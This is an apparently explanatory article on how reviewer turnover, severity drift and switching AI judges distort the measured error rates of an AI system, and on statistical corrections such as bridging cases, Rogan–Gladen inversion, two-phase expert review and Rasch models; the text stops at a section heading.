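Here *θ*₂ − *θ*₁ is the real change in the AI. The sum after it is the roster term, which multiplies each reviewer's change in share by that reviewer's severity.

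Suppose Maria judges the insurer's whole sample until Tom joins in April. On decisions of the same kind, Tom's flag rate is 4 percentage points higher than Maria's. If severity is measured relative to Maria, hers is 0 and Tom's is 4 points.

| | Rate Maria alone would report | Tom's share of cases | Added by Tom's severity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | 0% | 0 points | 5% |
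| April | 3% | 50% | 2 points | 5% |
| May | 3% | 75% | 3 points | 6% |
| June | 3% | 0% | 0 points | 3% |

The AI improves in April, but managers see no change because Tom's flags offset the improvement. In May the flag rate rises because he judges more of the sample, and in June it halves because he is on leave. If each reviewer's share of the sample had stayed the same throughout, the difference between the two reviewers would not have affected the trend.

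The calculation treats Tom's extra flags as a fixed 4 points. That is a fair approximation if most of them are false flags, because the share of correct decisions hardly changes from month to month.

### How a new reviewer hid an AI's improvement

Zhang and Esposito found that changes in who was reviewing affected scores enough to hide most of an AI's progress. The AI, called Zara, interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as latency (how long the AI takes to respond), interruptions and sound quality. The main measure was the average of the nine scores.

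Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took about half of each batch, while a third person scored 47 recordings in a single batch. On the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations (SD) lower than A's. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

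Zhang and Esposito separated the reviewers' effect on scores from the AI's in two stages. The first was a regression with one effect for each batch and one for each reviewer. Nine batches had scores from both A and B, so the gap between the two reviewers could be estimated. Zhang and Esposito then removed that gap to estimate the average score A would have given each batch. The second stage smoothed these estimates, treating each as a noisy measurement of a state that can change between batches. Each smoothed estimate also used data from neighbouring batches, with more weight on the more precise ones.

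The index rose by 0.102 SD a month with the adjustment and by 0.002 SD a month without it. The smoothed adjusted estimate rose by 0.53 SD over the whole period. The adjusted and unadjusted indexes diverged when B arrived. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 SD while the roster term fell by 0.34 SD, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 SD. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 SD a month.

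B's strictness varied by measure. The gap between B and A was 1.40 SD on latency but 0.13 on the structure of the conversation. B also reported critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped call, in 2.0% of interviews, against 5.0% for A. Part of that difference was because A had also scored the earlier batches, but within the same batches B's rate was still 2.2 percentage points lower. Treating B as uniformly strict would therefore have improved the comparison of index scores but worsened the comparison of critical failures.

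The adjustment assumes that A and B did not drift together. To check its result, Zhang and Esposito looked at support tickets, which come from job applicants rather than reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems in the same system. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but the firm was conducting roughly twice as many interviews by September, and tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month.

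Lenient reviewers can't make applicants complain less, so the tickets are evidence that the AI improved. They are weaker evidence of how much it improved, because only some applicants complain and their readiness to do so may have changed. Any two measures that move steadily for a few months will also move in either the same direction or opposite directions, so the match could be a coincidence. Shared drift could still account for part of the 0.53 SD, and so could a change in the applicants, since software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. An insurer could make a similar check with appeals and reopened claims.

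### What the adjustment requires

Reviewers have to receive cases without regard to difficulty. Suppose Tom is the senior reviewer and gets the fire claims, on which the AI errs more often. Some of his extra 4 points then come from the claims rather than his severity. If the insurer subtracts all 4 points, it will record an improvement in the AI that never happened. Software that assigns cases at random avoids this problem.

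Each reviewer's severity also has to stay roughly constant, although models such as the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* can relax this condition. In the interview study, the gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across the nine shared batches. The gap varied more than chance would explain, but it did not steadily widen or narrow. An average correction was therefore good enough for estimating a trend over several months, but not for estimating the exact level of any one batch.

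Finally, a chain of reviewers who overlapped has to link all the periods, but the reviewers at the two ends of the chain need not have worked in the same month. Suppose Maria and Tom both work in April, Tom and Priya both work in July, and Priya works alone in October. The insurer can measure the gap between Maria and Tom in April and the gap between Tom and Priya in July, then use both to estimate from Priya's October results what Maria would have reported that month.

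Every link between reviewers adds sampling error. If two reviewers judge 200 cases each in a month and both flag about 5%, the gap between them has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. Over two such links the margin grows to about 6 points, which is too wide to be useful when the error rate is 5%. Six months of overlap at each link would reduce it to about 2.5 points, so long overlaps are better than brief handovers. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), which compares AI agents on shared tasks, also requires an unbroken chain, and found that three links for each agent and each task were enough for stable results.

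Two reviewers' work can overlap even if they never judge the same case. Linacre (1997), in *Judging Plans and Facets*, describes an exam with 32 candidates, three essays each and 12 judges. Having every judge score every essay would produce 1,152 scores. The smallest workable plan needs only 96, one per essay. The judges can still be compared because each candidate's three essays go to three different judges. In an audit, a month's random sample can take the candidate's place. Tom and Maria judge different files, but the same AI produced them in the same month. Using fewer scores makes the comparison less precise. *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects* found that analysts could detect differences between raters under all three designs tested, but not equally well.

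### When the whole team changes at once

Suppose the insurer switches review companies at the start of June. The old team flagged 5% of decisions in May, and the new team flags 9% in June. Nobody worked in both months, so the two rates can't be linked through shared reviewers.

Analysts could attribute any part of the 4 points to the new team and the rest to the AI, and their model would fit the verdicts equally well. More data from June would not help, so they can only add an assumption. If they assume the teams are equally severe, the AI has become 4 points worse, whereas if they assume the AI hasn't changed, the new team is 4 points harsher. Linacre advises trying both kinds of assumption, which at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

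Bridging cases are files that both teams judge, so they show how the teams' standards differ. The easiest set to use is the May sample, because the old team has already judged it. The insurer mixes those 400 files into the new team's queue and hides the old verdicts. If the new team flags 8% of them and the old team flagged 5%, the new team is 3 points harsher on the same decisions. The insurer can use that figure to compare the months before the change with the months after it.

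If the two teams disagree on 7% of the files, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. With a fresh random sample of 400 May decisions, the margin would be about 3.4 points because the teams would have judged different cases. To avoid the rescoring trap, the insurer should use the whole May sample or a random part of it, not equal numbers of flagged and passed files.

The insurer can also link the two teams' results by having both teams work for the same month. This costs more, but the insurer doesn't have to restore old files, and everyone judges current decisions under ordinary conditions. Replacing reviewers one at a time creates the same link at little extra cost, provided each newcomer works for a while beside someone who stays.

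Medical schools have tested bridging in exams where examiners at different sites never see each other's students. In video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA), every examiner is asked to score the live students and a few filmed performances, which are used only to compare the examiners. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* describes one such exam, in which examiners took up only 242 of 512 opportunities to score a film, and nobody scored any at one station. An insurer can avoid that problem by placing bridging cases in the ordinary queue.

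### How large a bridge has to be

Removing the roster term introduces its own error, because the insurer can only estimate the gap between reviewers. If a reviewer's share changes by Δ*s*, leaving the term in causes an error of Δ*s* × *γ*, while removing it causes a typical error of Δ*s* × the standard error of *γ*. The adjustment therefore helps on average only if the true gap is larger than its standard error. In the example with two teams, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so adjusting for a true gap of 3 points would typically reduce the error, but adjusting for a gap of 1 point would increase it.

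Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated medical exams at two schools. They made the examiners stricter at the school with the better students, so the schools' average scores looked alike. When the difference in strictness was 20% of the scale, an adjustment based on four filmed performances per examiner removed 71% of the error in students' scores. When there was no difference, the same adjustment made the scores slightly less accurate. With only two films and half of the examiners taking part, it increased the error by 22%.

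Yeates and McCray suggest considering adjusted scores if the gap is around 10–20% of the scale. For a gap of 5–10%, they would keep the original scores and work with the examiners instead. These thresholds don't carry over directly to an audit, because a student in these simulations had only 6 to 18 station scores, while the insurer averages hundreds of verdicts and so has less random error.

The choice of bridging cases can matter as much as their number. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, used data from an exam with 113 students and four films per examiner. They deleted some of the films' scores and recalculated the adjustments. The median correlation between the new and original adjustments was 0.93 with three films, 0.85 with two and 0.52 with one. With one film, the figure ranged from 0.36 to 0.91 depending on which film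 they kept. These correlations measure stability rather than accuracy, because the original adjustments may themselves have been wrong.

Myford and Wolfe found in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* that low-scoring performances made the least stable links between examiners. Performances of uneven quality worked fairly well, though they were somewhat harder to score. An insurer could therefore add some doubtful files to the set that links its reviewers, but it should analyse them separately from the random sample.

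There is also research on how many people two periods need in common. Linacre had recommended at least five common raters and five common tasks, without giving a basis for the numbers. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, tested this by simulation:

- If all raters scored everything, one or two common raters and as many common tasks were usually enough.
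- If only two of ten raters scored each performance, the exams needed about six common raters and tasks in total.
- With 1,000 candidates and 20 raters, they needed ten to twelve.
- If about half of the common raters and tasks changed slightly between the exams, they needed one or two more.

In the last case the changes were random, so some raters became harsher and others milder. Adding common reviewers would not help if they all drifted the same way. An insurer with three reviewers can't have six in common anyway, so each of them has to judge more bridging cases.

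Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that a smaller bridge affected estimates of raters' severity more than estimates for the people and tasks they rated. If this holds for audits, a small bridge could be adequate for tracking how the AI's results change over time but not for identifying the harshest reviewer.

### Newcomers trained on their predecessors' answers

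An insurer may try to prevent a jump in severity by training new reviewers on cases that the old team has already answered, but the new reviewers then learn the old team's mistakes along with its standard.

In the earlier example, the AI gets 4% of decisions wrong and only 62.5% of the old reviewers' flags are right. If the key consists of those reviewers' ordinary verdicts, a newcomer who judges every case correctly will seem to miss more than a third of the errors in the key. A manager who trusted the key would retrain the newcomer unnecessarily.

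If newcomers learn to reproduce the key, the monthly figures stay comparable but wrong, and the audit keeps reporting 5.12% when the true rate is 4%. The insurer can do better by keeping two sets of answers. It can train newcomers on corrected answers prepared by experts, and use the old team's verdicts on a random set of bridging cases to measure how far the standard has moved.

The training cases can't also be used as bridging cases. Newcomers have learned the answers to them, so they may agree with the old team on those cases and still judge other cases more harshly.

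Keys can also accumulate changes as they pass from team to team. If each handover moves the flag rate up or down at random, typically by 1 point, the typical shift after four handovers is 2 points. Each step looks small if the insurer compares each team only with the one before it. If each new team also judges some of the original files, the insurer can measure the total shift directly, as long as the rules for those files haven't changed.

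### A new AI judge is a new reviewer

The roster term also applies when an AI judge replaces a person, or when one version of an AI judge replaces another. The old reviewer's share of reviews drops from 100% to zero at once, so the reported rate changes by the full difference in severity between the two.

AI judges can differ in severity far more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. On four sets of English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

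All 12 judges correlated about equally well with the human scores on the Brazilian essays (0.47 to 0.56), because a correlation ignores a constant difference. An insurer that chose a new judge by its correlation with the reviewers would get no warning of the jump. Using the judge more wouldn't remove the bias, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. The newer model was harsher in three pairs and more lenient in two. The largest change was between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, where the newer one scored the same essays 133 points lower. If a school had switched from the older version to the newer one between two equally good classes, the scores would have falsely shown a steep decline in writing. Correcting each version by its average gap from the human scores on 100 essays removed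 the false decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect the change in four of the five pairs. The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

Correcting the average doesn't make a judge agree with people about individual essays. Calibrating on 100 essays reduced the judges' typical error only from 191 points to 160. An insurer could accept that when estimating its overall error rate, because many of the remaining differences cancel out. Comparisons between kinds of claim are riskier, because on some of the exams the judges' severity depended on how good the essay was.

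Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that a new version can differ in ways that no constant can correct. They studied three families of downloadable models, which scored research proposals:

- The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 SD, mostly a plain shift in severity.
- The newer Gemma was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the order of the proposals changed.
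- The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version of an AI judge before it takes over, using about 200 scores on a fixed set of proposals. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the organisation should not use the new version. If the proposals are ranked in a different order, it should score the old material again or keep the old version. A correction is enough only if the new version is simply harsher or more lenient than the old one. The thresholds are provisional because they were set after Zhang and Yang had seen much of their data, but the test gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of models.

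An insurer running this test would need to include plenty of known errors. If the AI was right 95% of the time, even a judge that passed every decision would agree with perfect reviewers 95% of the time.

Scores can also shift because the old judge was wrong. The older Qwen had scored sound proposals too low, so its successor looked lenient partly because it was more accurate. Relying on a predecessor's answer key creates the same problem, and only cases with independently established answers can resolve it.

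A new AI judge has an advantage over a human replacement because it can review every archived audit sample, which gives the insurer verdicts from a single reviewer for all past months. Comparing those verdicts with the old judge's on the same files also provides a very large bridge between the two judges. But the old judge can assess new decisions only while that version is still available. One of Sunkavalli's judges became inaccessible after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

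## How can drifted judgements be corrected statistically?

An insurer can correct a drifted error rate if it has recently measured how its reviewers judge. The simplest method subtracts a measured shift from the reported rate, and the most complex ones model each reviewer's severity in each period. Every correction is an estimate, so it adds random error while removing bias. If the correction is based on too few cases, the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the reported rate.

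In the examples below, the AI gets 4% of decisions wrong, the insurer reviews 400 decisions a month, and reviewers have a sensitivity of 80%. Their specificity falls from 98% in May to 96% in June, so the reported rate rises from 5.12% to 7.04%.

### Subtracting the change on reference cases

The first method needs fixed reference cases but no right answers:

corrected rate = *r* − (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

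Here *r* is this month's reported rate, *a*₁ is the share of reference cases that reviewers flag this month, and *a*₀ is the share they flagged in the starting month.

Suppose the reference cases are 400 randomly chosen old decisions, 4% of them wrong. Reviewers flag about 5.12% of these cases in May and 7.04% in June. Subtracting the difference of 1.92 points from June's rate gives 5.12%, and managers rightly conclude that the AI has not changed. The corrected rate is still 1.12 points too high, because the method restores May's standard, which was already too harsh.

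Exam boards have used the same idea. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, markers rescored the first year's answers to a US state's tests so analysts could adjust for changes in marking before placing the second year's scores on the first year's scale. The Arena and Duke studies also subtracted a measured shift, though Duke had only one identical case per person and Arena had none.

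The method fails if the shift on the reference cases differs from the shift on ordinary ones. If half the reference cases were wrong decisions, the fall in specificity would raise their flag rate by only 1 point, so the correction would remove about half the drift. If the reference cases were doubtful ones, the correction would be far too large, because subtracting a 12-point rise from 7% gives a negative error rate.

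June's reported rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. So does the measured shift, if reviewers' mistakes on the two occasions are independent. The corrected rate therefore has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

### Inverting the reported-rate formula

To estimate the true rate and not just restore an old standard, the insurer can solve the reported-rate formula for *p*. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this solution in 1978 for disease surveys that rely on imperfect tests:

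true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With June's values, this gives (0.0704 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0304 / 0.76, or 4.0%. If the insurer still uses May's specificity of 98%, it gets 0.0504 / 0.78, or about 6.5%. Correcting with out-of-date values removes little of the bias, but makes the result look more trustworthy.

The denominator is known as Youden's index, *J*. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags correct and wrong decisions equally often, in which case the verdicts contain no information about the error rate. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the terms used here is

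variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*k*] / *J*²

*Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the size of the audit sample, and *m* and *k* are the numbers of known-wrong and known-correct cases used to measure the reviewers. Because *p* is small, the number of known-correct cases affects the variance far more than the number of known-wrong cases. In the East African HIV survey, the corrected prevalence had a standard error of 3.7 points, and about four-fifths of the variance came from the small sample used to measure specificity.

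*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the correction to AI judges, proposes choosing the mix of known cases that gives the narrowest confidence interval. For the insurer in June, that mix is about twelve known-correct cases for each known-wrong one. With 460 known-correct and 40 known-wrong cases, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.1 points.

### Impossible answers and reused measurements

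If the reported rate is lower than the false flags alone should produce, the formula gives a negative error rate. This can happen by chance, even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the AI improves until 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, and the insurer knows that specificity is exactly 98%. The corrected rate would still be negative in about one month in four. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. That is sensible for a single estimate, but it would make an average over many months too high, because it raises the low results without lowering the high ones.

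Studies of AI judges show other ways to get impossible or useless answers:

- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero, because the specificity came from only three labelled cases. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.
- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. The formula can't recover defects from a reported rate of zero.
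- *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) corrected 35 accuracy figures, and 30 of them came out above 100%. The cases were easier than those used to measure the judges' errors, so the correction was too large.
- *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 cases with known answers for each of two test conditions. The corrected difference between the conditions could have been anything from −15 to +20 percentage points.

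More known cases would have narrowed that last range, but they would not have shown that the judge was as accurate on the cases of interest as on the known ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the judge's accuracy differs between the two. An error in the assumed specificity produces an error about 1/*J* times as large in the corrected rate. This factor is about 1.3 for the insurer, whose judge has a *J* of almost 0.8, but it can be very large for a poor judge.

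Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but one AI judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing the first model's answers (*J* of 0.09) than the second's (0.38). Correcting the verdicts with one measurement of the judge's accuracy for both models, the usual shortcut, put the first model 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead. Measuring the judge separately on each model gave an interval that allowed for a lead, but it ran from about −64 to +53 points.

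Using May's specificity for June is the same shortcut as using one specificity for two models. The insurer needs to measure its reviewers again whenever it has reason to think that they or the cases have changed.

### Having experts re-judge part of the sample

In two-phase review, experts independently re-judge a random part of the audit sample, and the difference between their verdicts and the reviewers' corrects the rest:

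corrected rate = *R* − (*R*ₛ − *E*ₛ)

The corrected rate is *R* − (*R*ₛ − *E*ₛ), where *R* is the share of the whole sample that reviewers flag as wrong, and *R*ₛ and *E*ₛ are the shares of the re-judged part that reviewers and experts flag. Suppose reviewers flag 7% of June's sample, and experts re-judge 100 cases from it. If reviewers had flagged seven of those 100 and experts flag four, the corrected rate is 7% − (7% − 4%) = 4%. This is prediction-powered inference with reviewers in place of the AI judge.

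Two-phase review measures the reviewers on the current month's cases, so it doesn't rely on old values of sensitivity or specificity. It also makes better use of expert verdicts than the inversion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, the difference method has a smaller variance than the inversion when both use the same kind of randomly chosen expert verdicts. With 100 expert verdicts in June, the standard error would be about 2.1 points for the difference method and 2.6 for the inversion.

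However, the experts' 100 verdicts alone would give a standard error of 2.0 points. By June the reviewers raise so many false flags that subtracting their verdicts adds more noise than it removes. The insurer can avoid this by giving the reviewers' verdicts less weight:

corrected rate = *E*ₛ + *b*(*R* − *R*ₛ)

This is the difference method when *b* = 1, and it does not use the reviewers' judgements when *b* = 0. The best value in June is about 0.45, which reduces the standard error to 1.7 points.

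Choosing the cases for expert review by the reviewers' verdicts works even better. In June the reviewers flag about 28 decisions. If experts re-judge all 28 and a random 72 of the 372 passed decisions, the insurer can count the confirmed flags and estimate the missed errors from the passes. The standard error falls to about 1.3 points for the same 100 expert verdicts. But the estimate will jump from month to month, because each missed error the experts find adds 1.3 points to it.

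If experts re-judge only the flagged decisions, false flags disappear but missed errors remain, and the audit's error rate is 3.2%. This is closer to the true rate than 7.04%. A further fall in specificity wouldn't change it, but a fall in sensitivity to 60% would lower it to 2.4% without any warning.

### Two-phase review in the US food-assistance programme

The US government has long used two-phase review to set SNAP error rates, with federal reviewers checking some of the states' own reviews. The electronic Code of Federal Regulations gives the formula under *Determination of State agency program performance*:

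*y*′ = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

This is the weighted method applied to dollars. *X* is the average overpayment the state found in its full sample, *x* is the state's average in the re-reviewed cases, and *y* is the federal reviewers' average in those cases. The weight *b* measures how much the federal finding tends to rise when the state's finding rises by a dollar.

In an invented example, a state finds an average overpayment of $10 in its full sample. In the part that federal reviewers re-review, the state finds $9 and the federal reviewers find $12. If *b* is 0.9, the corrected average is 12 + 0.9 × (10 − 9) = $12.90. Dividing by an average benefit of $200 gives an overpayment rate of 6.45%. The government calculates the underpayment rate in the same way and adds the two rates. If a state completes less than 98% of its required reviews, the government increases the state's rates, so the state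 gains less by leaving awkward cases unfinished.

Another part of the code, *Federal monitoring*, sets a normal target of 150 to 400 re-reviewed cases for each state, depending on its caseload. A state that disagrees with a federal finding can take the case to an arbitrator who had no part in the re-review. States presumably dispute mostly findings that would raise their error rates, so arbitration may correct federal mistakes that overstate those rates more often than ones that understate them.

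These sample sizes leave a lot of uncertainty. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, report that federal reviewers re-review about a third of the states' cases and that a state's annual rate has an average standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The older financial penalties allow for this by applying only if the lower end of a state's confidence interval is too high two years in a row. The new rule on sharing benefit costs uses the estimate alone. At Montana's 2023 rate, chance would have made the state almost as likely to owe nothing as to owe 5% of its benefits. An insurer with a pass threshold must also choose between using the estimate alone and using its confidence interval, and a corrected rate needs the wider interval.

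The SNAP system also shows that the second phase can fail. Federal reviews had not stopped states from clearing errors before reporting them, and the USDA Office of Inspector General judged the federal checks inadequate. It recommended that the government consider a single review by federal staff or a third party. Federal reviewers work mainly from the household's file and the state's own review records, and they don't have to interview anyone. They can therefore miss whatever the state's reviewers left out, and they see the state's conclusion before reaching their own.

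An insurer should hide the reviewers' verdicts from its experts and give them the original file. It also has to check the experts for drift with fixed reference cases, because the method treats the experts' verdicts as the truth.

### Many-facet Rasch models

The methods so far correct the team's overall rate. Many-facet Rasch models, the kind behind the drift indices, can correct for the severity of each reviewer. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version for graded scores:

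ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ*ₙ − *δ*ᵢ − *ρ*ⱼ − *τ*ⱼₖ

The left side is the log-odds that output *n* gets score *k* rather than the score just below it. Better quality (*θ*ₙ) raises these odds, while a stricter question (*δ*ᵢ) or a harsher reviewer (*ρ*ⱼ) lowers them. The threshold *τ*ⱼₖ describes how reviewer *j* uses the scale, for example whether they avoid the lowest and highest scores.

Because the model works with odds, a reviewer's severity changes the probability of a flag more in doubtful cases than in clear ones. A reviewer who doubles the odds of a flag raises its probability from 1% to 2% on an obviously good decision, but from 50% to 67% on a doubtful one. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points from every case would miss this difference.

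Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI collected for its research on summarising news articles. Fifteen raters gave 6,312 sets of ratings to summaries from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers. The raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. Three raters were mostly harsh and three mostly lenient, and one of the harsh raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

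A model called T5 had the highest raw average score among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. The paper concludes that a system can look good in raw scores because its raters were lenient.

This ranking is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each system because they could not estimate a version with the system as an extra term. Comparing the results therefore assumes that the 19 scales are equivalent. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept.

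Like Zhang and Esposito's, their model gives each rater one severity for the whole period, so it can't correct drift.

### Linking a reviewer's severity from period to period

The obvious remedy is to estimate a separate severity for each reviewer in each month, but each estimate then rests on only one month's verdicts. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, linked the months in a chain. In the symbols used earlier for severity,

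*γ*ᵣₜ = *γ*ᵣ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + random step

Under the model, a reviewer's severity is usually close to the previous month's. The typical size of the monthly change, *σ*ᵣ, differs between reviewers, so it also measures how much each one drifts. If a normally steady reviewer appears much harsher in a month with few verdicts, the model treats most of the change as chance.

Uto tested the chain on simulated essay scores, with 100 to 500 essays, five or ten raters, and three or five periods. The table shows the typical error of the estimates, on a scale where the essays' true quality has a standard deviation of 1.

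| Scores per essay | Severity, no chain | Severity, with chain | Quality, no chain | Quality, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From every rater | 0.244 | 0.165 | 0.329 | 0.322 |
| From three raters | 0.336 | 0.247 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| From two raters | 0.401 | 0.277 | 0.569 | 0.552 |

When each essay had two scores, the chain made the estimates of severity about 30% more accurate but hardly improved the estimates of quality. Adding a third score improved the quality estimates far more. The chain is therefore more useful for finding out which reviewers have drifted than for judging individual cases. Uto generated the data from the model being tested, so results on real data would probably be less favourable.

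In one test, ten raters scored 134 real essays over four days. Uto asked five more raters to score in a biased way, three of them by changing their severity from day to day. The model recovered all three patterns. For example, the estimated severity of the rater asked to become steadily harsher rose from −1.19 to 0.32. These three raters also had some of the largest values of *σ*ᵣ. Most of the ordinary raters were steady, but one changed noticeably from day to day without being asked to. The chain also improved the model's fit to the data.

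The analyst has to specify in advance how much drift is likely. In Uto's simulations, assuming almost no drift flattened real changes when data were scarce, and allowing for a lot of drift made steady raters look unstable. A model that assumes judgements change in small steps would probably also be slow to reflect a sudden jump, such as one after a training day.

Uto's raters all scored the same essays in random order, so even a shift they all shared would have shown up as lower scores on later days. An audit reviews new decisions every month, so the chain still needs fixed reference cases to reveal a shared shift.

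### How long a severity estimate stays useful

If an insurer measures each reviewer only once, the resulting adjustment may not stay useful for the rest of the year. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) studied such fixed adjustments in a clinical skills exam for US medical licensing. It found that they could become much less useful over several months, and in some cases counterproductive. The paper suggests that the speed of this decline may depend on the rating scale.

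Subtracting a reviewer's old severity from new judgements can add more error than it removes. Suppose reviewers' severities vary equally in both periods, and the correlation between a reviewer's old and new severity is *c*. The subtraction leaves 2(1 − *c*) times the original variance, so it helps only if *c* is above 0.5.

Among the Slovenian essay markers that Zupanc and Štrumbelj studied, the correlations between markers' severity in different years ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. At a correlation of 0.45, subtracting last year's severity in full would increase the variance in severity by 10%, while subtracting 45% of it would reduce the variance by about 20%. The markers may have been more consistent than this suggests, because errors in the severity estimates lower the correlation. Still, an insurer with an old adjustment should apply only part of it, and less as time passes.

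### When the uncorrected rate is more accurate

The uncorrected rate is more accurate when its squared bias is smaller than the variance a correction would add. The table compares the methods for the insurer's sample of 400, assuming that the experts are always right and that the reference cases resemble ordinary ones.

| Method | Extra reviews per month | Typical total error, May | Typical total error, June |
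|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Subtract the change since May | 400 reference cases | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Inversion, current values | 500 known cases | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Inversion, May's values | 500 known cases in May only | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Experts re-judge a random 100, plain difference | 100 by experts | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Experts re-judge a random 100, best weight | 100 by experts | 1.6 | 1.7 |
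| Experts re-judge all flags and some passes | 100 by experts | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In May, the reported rate is 1.12 points too high, and inverting the formula would make the rate slightly less accurate on average. The insurer would need about 800 known-correct cases, rather than 460, for the inversion to improve accuracy. In June, the bias is 3.04 points, and about 80 known-correct cases are enough. Fiedler cites a 2003 paper by Matthias Greiner that had already shown that, in disease surveys, the corrected estimate can have a larger total error than the uncorrected one.

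Correction is more useful over longer periods, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. If the insurer combined three months like May, with new known cases each month, the typical error would be about 1.0 point with the inversion and 1.3 without it. An insurer could therefore publish uncorrected monthly rates and a corrected quarterly rate.

For a trend, if reviewers stay the same and the AI's error rate changes little, the bias is nearly the same every month and mostly cancels when the insurer compares two months. Without correction, the difference between two months like May has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Correcting each month with its own 500 known cases would increase that to about 2.3 points.

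## Can reviewers be held to one standard, and should they be?

An insurer would have less drift to correct if its reviewers kept to one standard. The usual methods are training, feedback and recertification, and their results are mixed. One argument for letting the standard change is that people partly find out what matters by judging cases.

### Telling examiners how severe they are

The simplest feedback shows reviewers how their verdicts compare with their colleagues'. In *“On the same page”?*, Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (2017) tried this with 16 general practitioners who examined medical students in Queensland. Each received a summary of all the examiners' marks over the previous 18 months, with a code to identify their own.

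The feedback had no significant effect on differences in severity once the researchers allowed for how hard the cases were. Strict examiners became milder on one of the two types of case, but extreme results tend to be less extreme the next time anyway, and the study had no comparison group because every examiner got the feedback. Only eight examiners marked both before and after it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Seven of the fifteen examiners who answered a survey did not plan to change anything.

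The examiners also rated their own strictness. Before the feedback, these ratings correlated with measured severity at 0.29 and 0.67 on the two types of case. Afterwards the correlations were −0.52 and −0.80, so Sturman and colleagues concluded that the examiners' self-knowledge had become worse. This conclusion needs some caution, because the paper elsewhere describes the same figures as correlations with average marks. Strict examiners give low marks, so if that description is right, a negative correlation would mean they judged their own strictness well.

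Examiners' severity had been unstable even before the feedback. The correlation between their average marks in 2012 and early 2013 was only 0.42 on one type of case and 0.18 on the other. A summary of an examiner's past 18 months may therefore not reflect how severe that examiner is now.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay markers in five successive periods. While marking was still under way, they passed the results to "table leaders", who explained them to the markers. The markers' severities moved towards the average. However, a planned comparison with markers who got no feedback failed, probably because the table leaders' knowledge of the results affected both conditions. The markers might therefore have converged without any feedback, by working together.

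Convergence would make the insurer's error rate depend less on who is on duty. It would not stop the team's average from moving.

### Training with worked examples

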